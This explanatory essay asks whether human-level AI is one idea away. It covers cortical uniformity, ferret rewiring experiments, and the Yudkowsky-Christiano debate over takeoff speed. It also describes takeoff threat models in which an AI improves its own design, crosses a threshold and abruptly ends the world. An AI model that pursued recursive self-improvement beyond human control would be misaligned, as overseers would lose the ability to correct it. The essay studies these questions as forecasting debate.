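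In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch places the decisive change before *Homo sapiens*. He writes that our ancestors of that time could imitate complex behaviours that were new to them, which no living ape can do and no AI could do when he was writing in 2019. The knowledge they passed on this way then drove the evolution of larger memories and lighter skeletons. If so, many of the edits were consequences of D, and D is even smaller than the full list suggests. On his account, apes and AI also lack the same thing. The human-ape difference would then be the right place to look for it, but only if AI has everything else that D needs.

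### One learning procedure for the whole cortex

The best reply to the objection is that A, B and C may be simple too. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area of the neocortex does basically the same thing. Visual areas would then differ from auditory ones mainly because they receive signals from the eyes instead of the ears. Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld computer company Palm, popularized the idea in his book *On Intelligence* (2004).

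In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, describes the cortex under this hypothesis as general-purpose tissue. It learns to process images if it gets visual signals and to control muscles if it is connected to them. Byrnes allows that the procedure's settings, such as the density of particular types of neuron, differ from place to place, and that the genome roughly specifies which areas connect to which.

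Neither complication has to add much to the description. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues mapped 180 areas in each half of the human cortex. A table recording whether each area in one half sends signals to each of the others needs 180 × 179 yes-or-no entries, or about 4 kilobytes. Byrnes worried that the diagram might involve millions of connections among thousands of tiny regions, but even a list of one million connections among 3,000 regions takes only a little over half a megabyte. If the learning procedure is also short, the whole recipe for a cortex could be short, and an ape's brain would depend on few ideas beyond those engineers already have or could soon find.

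The hypothesis began with anatomy. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, early studies counted 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, whatever the area or species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. Researchers also used recordings from the visual cortex of cats to draw a wiring diagram of a "canonical microcircuit", which they expected to find in other areas and species. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* considers the many similarities between areas strong support for this idea. However, anatomists have only recently been able to map every connection in a piece of cortex large enough to contain the full circuit, and only in small parts of the mouse brain.

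### The rewired ferrets

Similar wiring does not prove that two areas could do each other's work. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested whether they could by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. The surgery did not touch the cortex itself, which then developed with signals from the eye instead of the ear.

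In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at one particular angle. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports similar neurons in the rewired auditory cortex, which were as selective as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets but less neatly arranged. In the visual cortex, neurons with different preferred angles sit around central points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired cortex had 1.1 such points per square millimetre, while normal visual cortex had 4.5. Its connections between distant neurons were intermediate between the usual auditory and visual patterns. Signals from the eye had shaped the tissue a good deal, without making it the same as visual cortex.

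von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, asked whether the animals could use these signals. They trained ferrets, each rewired on one side of the brain, to respond in one way to light and in another to sound. The ferrets still treated light as light when the normal visual pathway on the rewired side was gone. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped detecting light on the affected side but still responded to sound.

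In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results but think people have read too much into them. The behavioural test required a ferret only to detect a light, not to tell one angle from another, so it did not show that the animal used the newly tuned neurons to tell angles apart. Auditory and visual cortex were also already similar. Both receive signals from the thalamus in the same layer, amplify them and sharpen them by inhibiting neighbouring neurons. Nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

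This criticism weakens Mountcastle's proposal less than it weakens the idea that brain areas can change their function. If sound and sight already go through the same operations, the auditory cortex can handle signals from the eye without changing what it does. Von Melchner and her co-authors drew much the same conclusion. The ferrets are therefore fairly good evidence for a shared procedure in the areas that first receive signals from the senses, but we learn little from them about the areas people use to plan or reason, which matter more for general intelligence.

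Brain damage in infants provides evidence about some of those areas. If any patch of cortex could learn any task, a newborn who has a stroke should recover well by using spare tissue elsewhere. Makin and Krakauer report that most such children have lifelong disabilities. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the brain, but they rely on the matching areas on the right, which also take part in language in healthy people. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but weaker evidence against the version with an inborn wiring diagram, since spare tissue might be able to learn language but lack the necessary connections.

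### Evidence that cortical areas differ

Some anatomists doubt that there is a standard circuit. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that researchers based the standard circuit on the primary visual cortex. That area may be the most extreme case in the brain, with very densely packed neurons in sharply separated layers. Most other areas have fewer neurons and less distinct layers, and studies have found that their internal wiring differs too. In macaques and marmosets, certain neurons have simple branches in the primary visual cortex and increasingly elaborate ones in later visual areas. *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic “Loops”* concludes from differences in circuitry that the idea of a common calculation is hard to endorse.

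Byrnes would treat many of these differences as settings of one procedure. That is possible, because changing a few numbers in a program can make it behave very differently. But the hypothesis becomes hard to test if every difference counts as a setting. A clear test would be to write a single program that can do the work of several quite different cortical areas with only its settings changed. Nobody has written one that does this as the cortex does.

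In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) noted that after nearly four decades, neuroscientists still did not agree on whether a canonical circuit exists. They suspected that the cortex combines a variety of elementary operations, and listed ten kinds of computation that a single procedure would have to account for. One was variable binding, the temporary attachment of a particular item to a general role, such as "you" to the role of subject in a sentence. In a 2020 post replying to the paper, Byrnes suggested how one procedure might produce each of the ten. For variable binding, he proposed that the cortex builds small predictive models and combines them, so that a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" make a model of a purple jar. He offered a sketch rather than a working program, and later warned that the post contained mistakes.

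The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a general procedure more completely. In a debate on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he denied that any "wonder algorithm" exists and expected AI to consist of better and better gadgets, each suited to its own goals.

The number of procedures matters less for description length than this dispute suggests. Ten procedures of 10 kilobytes each would fit in 100 kilobytes, which is still tiny. But the number does matter for Deutsch's next step, where he infers from the small amount of information that only one idea is missing. If Marcus and his co-authors are right, the missing information could be short and still consist of ten ideas that people would have to find separately.

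### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a conclusion close to Deutsch's. He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as 100 million repeating units that begin with random connections and learn nearly everything. It let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles the problems our ancestors faced on the savannah. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain.

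Byrnes argues that the procedure behind this must be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, but he thinks no one has found it yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that sees, speaks and invents things, but so far such theories have produced only toy models. Byrnes guesses that once someone finds the procedure, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train and run a human-level system. Deutsch has made a similar guess about his own computer.

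Byrnes argues that companies could have spent billions on AI without finding a simple procedure, because simple ideas can be hard to find. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when he wrote but might turn out to have an elegant proof. He doesn't expect language models to find the core by themselves, and thinks they will help only in the way that search engines and programming tools do.

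A reader who replied to Byrnes questioned how much work a simple core would save. Modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet researchers needed years to get from that core to the models of 2025. The reader also thought the brain looked far more complicated than a language model. So even if a short description of the cortex exists, it may leave out much of the adjustment needed to turn a toy into a useful system.

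The limit set by the genome is weaker support than Byrnes suggests. Forty megabytes is small compared with the information in the brain's connections, but it is enough for a very complicated program. The limit shows that the recipe is finite and manageable, but the case for its being simple depends on the disputed evidence about the cortex.

Deutsch and Byrnes both expect a compact idea to be missing from AI, but Deutsch thinks apes lack it too, while Byrnes's account implies that they have it. Chimpanzees and mice both have a neocortex, so if its learning procedure is the key idea, it evolved long before there were any apes and belongs with A, B and C. The later changes in our ancestors may mostly have provided more cortex to run the procedure on, as Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest. Byrnes mentions how little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, but this cannot show that a procedure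 we share with them is simple.

### Starting from a language model

When Deutsch wrote his essay, engineers had almost nothing to start from. In 2026 they can start from a language model that can converse, write software and prove theorems. Such a model has abilities that no ape has, but it lacks some that apes and many simpler animals have.

Lasting learning from experience is the clearest example. A chimpanzee that finds fruit in a tree can come back to it later. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and these normally stay fixed after training. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but its weights keep none of it afterwards unless developers train the model again. Other software can save notes for the model to read next time, which partly makes up for this but doesn't change the weights. Many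 researchers now aim to make models learn continually.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has pointed to another difference of this kind. At a 2026 event described by the software company Workday, he said that such models currently lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly while the network is in use and so hold a lot of recent information. He believes connections in the brain work this way. If that is true of brains in general, apes have fast weights too.

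Suppose a model has some equivalent of D but lacks B, the ability to keep learning. Comparing humans with apes cannot reveal B, because both species have it. The information for B is somewhere in the DNA they share, so the short list of edits between them does not limit how much information B requires. A second reader in the LessWrong discussion foresaw this situation, writing that what AI lacked was "not what separates us from the apes". The reader expected a machine with the abilities of both apes and existing AI to be a strong AI.

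If a model lacks only D, Deutsch's argument works much as he intended. If it lacks both B and D, the genetic difference limits only the length of D. Or a language model may do what people do by different means, with parts that do not correspond to A, B, C or D, in which case adding D might not help it.

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that using language shows a model has D. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a language that nobody had taught them, but he expects that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar. On his account, language models get their ability by imitating people who already had whatever apes lack. Deutsch could say the same of a model's explanations. That description may no longer fit systems that find new proofs. Even if it does, the models may also lack abilities that animals have, and Deutsch's argument would then explain only part of what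 is missing.

Comparing AI with animals can help separate these cases. If a machine fails at something a chimpanzee can do, it must lack something chimpanzees have. The comparison is less informative when both fail, because they may fail for different reasons. An engineer deciding what to build next would therefore learn more from a list of things that mice or apes can do and AI cannot than from the DNA changes in the human lineage.

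Description length alone does not show how far a present model is from a human mind. It guarantees only that starting from the model cannot make the remaining description much longer than starting from nothing, because an engineer can always ignore the model. A model's size also does not show how much it shortens the work. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, about 450 times as much as the human genome. Most of that is knowledge absorbed from text, which a newborn child does not have.

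An ability that apes share with us could still turn out to be simple. The sea slug *Aplysia* has only about 20,000 neurons, yet after repeated shocks it reacts more strongly to a touch, sometimes for weeks, so lasting learning in its basic form does not need a very complicated brain. Adding lasting learning to a network that already holds a large part of human knowledge may be much harder, because changing the weights to store something new can damage what they already store, and the network has far more stored than a sea slug does.

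## Whether human evolution predicts a sudden jump in AI

If AI lacks only one part, such as lasting learning, adding that part might make it far more capable almost at once. Human evolution looks like a precedent, because a fairly short list of genetic edits separates us from chimpanzees, yet only people have landed on the Moon. Some people who have used this comparison to predict how AI will develop expect a *discontinuity*, a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Deutsch did not use the comparison to predict AI's development.

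### Small changes to a brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the argument in most detail. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines how much one gains by further improving a mind that is already fairly good. If each improvement took ten times as much work as the one before, AI would soon level off. He saw no sign of this in human evolution. About 3.2 million years passed between the ape-like *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and ourselves.

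The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better "algorithms" rather than size. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that size mattered more than he thinks. On either account, modest changes to the brain had very large practical effects.

Yudkowsky also argued that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous, for instance, and none has a poison so much better that it has driven out the rest. He accepts that natural selection probably acted more strongly on brains in the later period, which would make the later improvements look easier than they were. But a mutation with a tiny advantage usually dies out by chance, so the later mutations must have brought their carriers real benefits. This is a fair reason to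 think that improving a brain still paid off as our ancestors approached the human level, but it doesn't show how fast AI will pass through the same range.

Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, with chimpanzee intelligence as the cake. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach the human level, since they would already have rebuilt almost everything that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. He adds that a capable AI could work on its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next, whereas natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly steady pressure.

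### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that before anyone builds an excellent version of a technology, somebody has usually built a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Chimpanzees look like an exception, because they are biologically close to us but useless at doing science.

Christiano argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring, which takes skills that overlap only slightly with those needed for science or technology. There could therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at technology or at building on one another's knowledge, even though selection did not favour them. Selection also cannot favour a trait now for the help it will give distant descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge even if the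 whole group benefits.

When an animal's way of life changes, selection can quickly begin to favour different abilities, and a neglected ability may then improve very fast. Suppose breeders who have selected greyhounds for speed for centuries begin to select for sense of smell. The dogs' sense of smell would probably improve quickly at first, because the easy improvements would still be available. That would not show that it always improves in leaps.

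Developers, by contrast, keep the AI systems that are most useful. If a change would make a weak system much more useful, they have a strong reason to adopt it as soon as they find it. Christiano therefore expects useful abilities to appear earlier than they did in evolution, in systems weaker than a human, and then to grow more smoothly.

Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, reached a similar view in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. They find what they call the "hominid variation" argument for a jump weak but regard the question as open. They point out that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that humans may not be disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids. If they are right, it should be possible to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human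 abilities. They would take the argument more seriously if individual humans proved radically superior to apes at something evolution had plausibly selected for, even indirectly.

The experiments with apes and children do not clearly meet that condition. Children learned to pick the odd one out far faster than chimpanzees, but neither species' ancestors relied on that skill to survive. Chimpanzees matched toddlers at finding hidden food and choosing tools.

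Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not selected for the ability to build nuclear plants, but pointed out that people built them with brains that selection had shaped for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people. He argued that a small addition to an ape's brain can therefore bring an enormous range of new abilities, whatever selection favoured at the time. He thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default without defending it, and asked where one could find a company with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value.

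Evolution shows that such an addition exists, but not that developers will reach it as evolution did, with nothing useful along the way. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, may follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution. He thought this only made a smooth path possible, and he objected to treating it as the expected one.

### Ngo's two doubts

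Christiano's reply is strongest if evolution missed something easy and developers will not do the same. Richard Ngo questioned both assumptions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

Ngo asked whether simple changes would have made apes much better at culture (skills such as language, imitation and teaching). If so, our ancestors' leap came from an ability that selection had neglected. If not, culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and even someone breeding apes for culture would see little progress at first and then a great deal. He put the chance that simple changes would have been enough at 50 per cent.

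One reason for doubt is that the value of copying rises steeply with accuracy. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes on average with the tenth learner. At 95 per cent it comes with the twentieth, and at 99 per cent with the hundredth. A modest improvement in memory or attention could let knowledge last long enough for people to build on it. On the other hand, a speaker needs a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies, so selection for the beginnings of language may have been weak even where it would have helped everybody. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to altruism, perhaps by starting with relatives. Ngo still thought it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

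He was more doubtful that developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, giving this a 30 per cent chance. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. Developers also leave the details of a modern network to the training process, and may train it on whatever is easiest to measure in the hope that wider abilities follow. In that case they would resemble evolution more than Christiano assumes.

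The longer an idea goes unnoticed while computing power grows, the bigger the jump could be when someone finds it. This would happen if the idea multiplied the effectiveness of whatever computers were available. For example, an idea that makes every computer ten times as effective would give a laboratory with one computer the equivalent of nine more, and a laboratory with a thousand computers the equivalent of nine thousand more.

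Christiano's reply would have only a 15 per cent chance of being right if it needed both of Ngo's conditions and they were independent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden jump, because he thought the whole argument speculative. His condition for developers is also too strict, because they can miss an idea for years without causing a jump if its first version is crude. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he thought people usually build the first version of something somewhat before it would be a very big deal, rather than after, and that this timing is what matters. Ngo also points out that people can fill the gaps in a half-finished AI system, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself to survive.

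### If culture made the difference

If our ancestors' leap came mainly from cumulative culture, we could learn little from the human record about how much a better brain helps. An AI trained on what people have written would also already have the benefit of culture, so it could not gain it a second time.

Yudkowsky took this objection seriously in 2013, but replied that humans may have only just begun to share knowledge well. People explain things slowly and forget most of what they hear, while AIs might copy complete skills from one to another. He imagined thousands of telepathic Einsteins. He acknowledged that the step from no sharing to a little might be worth more than all later steps combined. But he noted that printing seems to have brought larger returns than writing did, which would be odd if nearly all the benefit came at the start.

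In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects a related argument that AI training will build something that improves faster than training itself can, just as evolution, a slow process, built a much faster one inside human heads. One difference is that genes pass on almost nothing an animal learns, so most of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Our ancestors got around this obstacle through culture. AI developers never faced it, since they can train each new model on everything people have written down.

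Present models lack an equivalent of human culture, because the many copies of a model normally learn nothing lasting from their conversations. If developers solved continual learning and let the copies pool what they learned, models would gain a new way to accumulate knowledge, much as humans did through culture. This gap is a better reason to expect a jump than the human-ape comparison alone, because filling it could plausibly cause one. But developers could also introduce shared learning in weak versions that improve over several years.

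### Smooth growth and thresholds

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In the supplement's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they accept that AI progress looks smooth by some measures but argue that smooth growth can still lead to a sudden change.

Their example is nuclear fission. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Suppose a pile of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons. If *k* is 0.999, practically none are left after 10,000 rounds. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 22 million. Individual atoms split in the same way whether *k* is below or above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled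 every two minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares think our ancestors crossed such a threshold. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved gradually, with the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, until a huge gap in ability opened between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the threshold was, or what it would be for AI. For AI, it might involve long-term memory, continual learning, or the ability to design better AI. They add that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because models have had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

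They also warn that AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, whereas the human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But a thousandfold increase is about five fourfold increases, and although the models improved enormously, none of those increases set off runaway growth. Size alone therefore does not seem to be the threshold, at least in that range.

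The chain reaction shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. Whether intelligence works this way depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Comparisons with uranium or apes cannot establish that. Smooth progress could still be fast. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano described AI doubling the speed of AI research within a year, doubling it again in six months, and again in three. If that series continued, all the doublings would happen within two years.

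### The forecasts and the record to late 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano both discussed what they expected from Codex, the programming model that OpenAI had just released, and from AI more widely.

| Subject | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tools | Steady improvement, with earnings starting below $10 million a year and then doubling yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would be very surprising |
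| AI research | AI gradually takes over more of the work | An unusual prototype might cross the threshold before AI automates much research |
| World economy | Output doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one | Output stays on trend until AI abruptly ends the world |

Programming tools improved much as Christiano expected, through many versions, each somewhat more useful than the last. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares cite METR's measurements as an example of smooth progress. Christiano was much too cautious about earnings. His figure of $10 million in 2021, doubling every year, comes to $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its programming tool Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a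 year, six months after its public release. That is closer to the jumpier income that Yudkowsky had suggested he might bet on.

AI has also taken over research gradually, though quickly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. Someone who checked only once a year would have seen a jump. But more automation has not clearly brought faster progress. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said a month later that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

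Mathematics is the area where AI progress looks most like crossing a threshold. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. But models had been getting better at easier mathematics for years. A problem counts as unsolved until somebody finishes it, so the number of solved problems can jump even if the underlying ability improves steadily.

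The economy has so far stayed near its trend, as Yudkowsky expected. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, and called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". This also fits Christiano's view, since he did not claim that the fast growth would have begun by now. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains how AI can progress steadily but have little effect on total output until late. For example, if AI starts at a thousandth of the economy and triples every year while everything else stands still, total output is only about 8 per cent higher after four years, but more than three times as high after seven.

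The evidence so far counts more against the comparison with apes than against either man's forecast. No AI has ever had a chimpanzee's full set of animal abilities and lacked only one part of human intelligence. Language models lack the lasting memory that much simpler animals have, so engineers have reproduced many human abilities without the animal abilities that came before them in evolution. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in a 2013 footnote, writing that a machine might match *Homo erectus* on most problems without being built anything like one. He thought reaching the human level could then take much longer than the fossils suggest.

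In 2021, Yudkowsky also asked what kind of AI could have large economic effects without being able to improve itself into something far more powerful. Today's language models already do much useful work without having improved themselves this way, which supports Christiano. But Yudkowsky had not ruled out such systems, and smooth progress so far is compatible with a threshold ahead. The physicist Enrico Fermi understood how neutrons behave, so he could calculate that the chain reaction in the Chicago pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody can make such a calculation for AI. A forecast that doesn't specify where the threshold lies is hard to refute, and for the same reason it gains little support from each year without a sudden jump.

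### A jump without a new idea

A jump would not show that one idea had been missing. The 57th layer of Fermi's pile made the chain reaction self-sustaining, but it consisted of the same uranium and graphite as the others. Yudkowsky described three ways an AI might start improving itself without levelling off: researchers make a basic breakthrough, a collection of self-modifying programs gradually gets good enough, or somebody spends an unprecedented amount on computing power. Only the breakthrough requires a new idea. He and Soares also suggest that our ancestors may have needed many abilities, each of which had to be good enough before the combination could work.

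A missing idea need not cause a jump either. Engineers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that researchers can draw graphs on which it was not a very large improvement over competing designs, and chatbots did not become widely used for another five years. The idea that completes AGI could have a similarly modest effect at first. AI Impacts treats the argument that intelligence may depend on "one algorithm" separately from the argument about human evolution. If researchers already have that algorithm, they may mostly need to add hardware and adjust the algorithm.

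Deutsch and Yudkowsky also disagree about how an AI could surpass humans. Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, so a machine that gained the missing program could surpass us only in speed and memory. Yudkowsky thinks we may be barely past the threshold of general thought. He points out that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He argues that an immortal person with endless paper could work through a program simulating the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand the algebra. Deutsch could answer that someone who fails to learn it lacks only time, memory or interest. If Deutsch is right, an AI might leap to the human level but could not make another leap of that kind beyond it.

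## How large a single idea can be

Deutsch expects the missing idea to be one of the best ever, but he also thinks it "cannot be all that difficult". Both can be true, because an idea can be large in one way and small in another.

### Length, search difficulty and effect

The length of an idea is how long it takes to state to someone who knows the background. Its search difficulty is how much work it takes to find, and its effect is how much changes once people have it. A password shows how little these depend on one another. A random 12-character password takes a few seconds to write down, but a computer making a billion guesses a second would need about 15 million years to try every possibility. The password's effect depends on the account it opens.

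An idea can also be short to write down but hard to find. Turing needed several pages of instructions to describe his universal machine in 1936. Sixty years later, Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with only four internal states and six symbols. Its table of instructions has 24 entries with 49 possibilities each, or about 135 bits, as much as 17 typed characters. This short machine was harder to find than Turing's long one. A blind search would have about 2¹³⁵ (4 × 10⁴⁰) tables of that size to check, and each additional bit would double that number.

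| Idea | Length once stated | Search difficulty | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A few sentences | High: breeders had known most of the relevant facts for thousands of years | Explains how living things come to suit their surroundings |
| Universal computer | 135 bits in a compact version | Moderate: about a year, once Turing had the right problem | One machine can do the work of all others |
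| Transformer | About 300 lines of code | Lower: one team, using parts that others had recently published | The basis of modern chatbots |

Natural selection is the idea that when animals vary and their young inherit the differences, the variants that leave more young will spread. When the biologist Thomas Huxley first understood this, he thought, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" Darwin had the idea in 1838 after reading Thomas Malthus on population, and Alfred Russel Wallace found it independently twenty years later, with Malthus also in mind.

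Turing's problem led him more directly to his idea. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Turing heard about the question in a lecture course in 1935. To prove that no such procedure exists, he first had to define exactly what a procedure is, and that work led to the universal machine. But engineers in Manchester didn't run a program stored in an electronic computer's own memory until 1948.

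### Easy to state and hard to find

Deutsch's remarks are compatible if his comparison of human and ape DNA limits the idea's length, while "one of the best ideas ever" describes its effect. He blames misconceptions about knowledge for the lack of progress, so he can also think that the idea is very hard to find now but would be much easier to find once people asked the right question, as happened with Turing.

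However, in the text of the essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch also argues that the answer cannot be all that difficult, because the information must lie in the few genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. This is a good reason to think the answer is not complicated, but it doesn't show that the answer is easy to find, because we can't infer from the length of a successful list of genetic changes how many lists of the same length would have been useless. Deutsch's hope of an easy search therefore has to rest on his philosophy of knowledge alone.

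For the same reason, needing only one more idea does not mean that human-level AI will come soon, as Deutsch himself accepts. One hard idea can take longer to find than two easy ones. Aristotle arguably needed only one idea to explain why animals suit their surroundings, and naturalists in 1800 still needed it more than two thousand years later.

### Whether the transformer was one idea

It is also hard to say what counts as one idea. The researchers at Google who introduced the transformer called their 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", which suggests a single one. Attention is a way for a network to decide which other words matter to the word it is processing. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, known as its query, key and value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take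 a weighted average of the values. In matrix form, with *d* the length of each key, this is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

In "the dog barked because it was hungry", the network can give "dog" a large weight when it processes "it".

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already added attention to a recurrent network for translation in 2014. A recurrent network reads one word after another and carries a summary forward. The Google team removed the recurrent part. They used residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues had made popular in image recognition in 2015. With these, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which gives the signal a direct path through the network. Without such a path, if 50 layers each passed on only 90 per cent of a signal, about half a per cent would remain. The team also used layer normalisation, published in 2016,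 which rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them from becoming too large or too small.

Much of the transformer's benefit came from its use of parallel hardware. A recurrent network must finish one word before starting the next, so reading a thousand words takes a thousand sequential steps. During training, a transformer can process all those words at once through large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. This advantage would disappear on a machine that could only do one calculation at a time.

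The transformer needed more than attention. In 2021 Yihe Dong and colleagues showed that in a stack of attention layers alone, the representations of different words quickly become almost identical. Residual connections help to prevent this. A researcher in 2016 was one idea away from the transformer, which was to drop the recurrent part. Someone starting in 2012 also lacked attention for translation, layer normalisation and a practical way of training very deep networks. The number of missing ideas therefore depends on the starting point, just as description length does.

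### A rule for counting

Without a rule for what counts as one idea, the claim that AI is "one idea away" is almost impossible to refute. Every invention that needs new ideas is one idea away just before somebody finds the last one. The last idea also tends to get too much credit. If two changes do nothing separately but together make a program a hundred times as fast, whichever comes second will look like the breakthrough.

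To be testable, the claim that AGI is one idea away would have to specify a starting point, such as everything researchers had published by the end of 2026. It would also have to specify the test a machine must pass to count as AGI and define what counts as one idea. A change could count as one idea if an engineer who knows the starting point could learn it from a ten-page document, and if leaving out any part would remove most of its benefit. The claim would then mean that with one such document and ordinary engineering, a competent team could build a machine that passes the test. It would be false if the team also needed a second document.

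The ten-page limit is arbitrary, and nobody can run the test before the idea exists, but the rule would stop people from combining several discoveries under one name afterwards. Continual learning, for instance, would count as one missing idea only if a single compact change supplied it, not if engineers needed separate solutions for storing new facts, protecting old ones and deciding what to keep.

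The rule also needs a check on computing power. If a team could pass the test without the idea by using a bigger computer, the idea saved money but was not a key idea in the sense of being necessary for AGI.

### The case for many parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligence has no single principle. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asked what magical trick makes us intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought our intelligence came from having a great variety of methods. He was impressed by plays and symphonies, but also by people's ability to go through life without sticking a fork in an eye or leaving a room by the window.

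Minsky described the mind as a society of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. A child building a tower, for example, uses one process to find a block, another to grasp it and another to put it in place. Any single method works badly on some problems, but a mind with many methods can switch when one gets stuck. If he was right, finding one general principle would still leave most of the work to be done.

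The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. Most of the value of tools lies in the more specific ones, and he sees no reason intelligence should be different. A summary of the same interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, adds that people often reduce academic fields to simple essences, while living things and industry progress through "lots of little things". A physicist can explain the principle of a car engine on one page, but a car has thousands of parts, and most of the past century's improvements were to those parts. Hanson also attributes human language and culture to several modest changes in the brain, which fits what geneticists have found so far.

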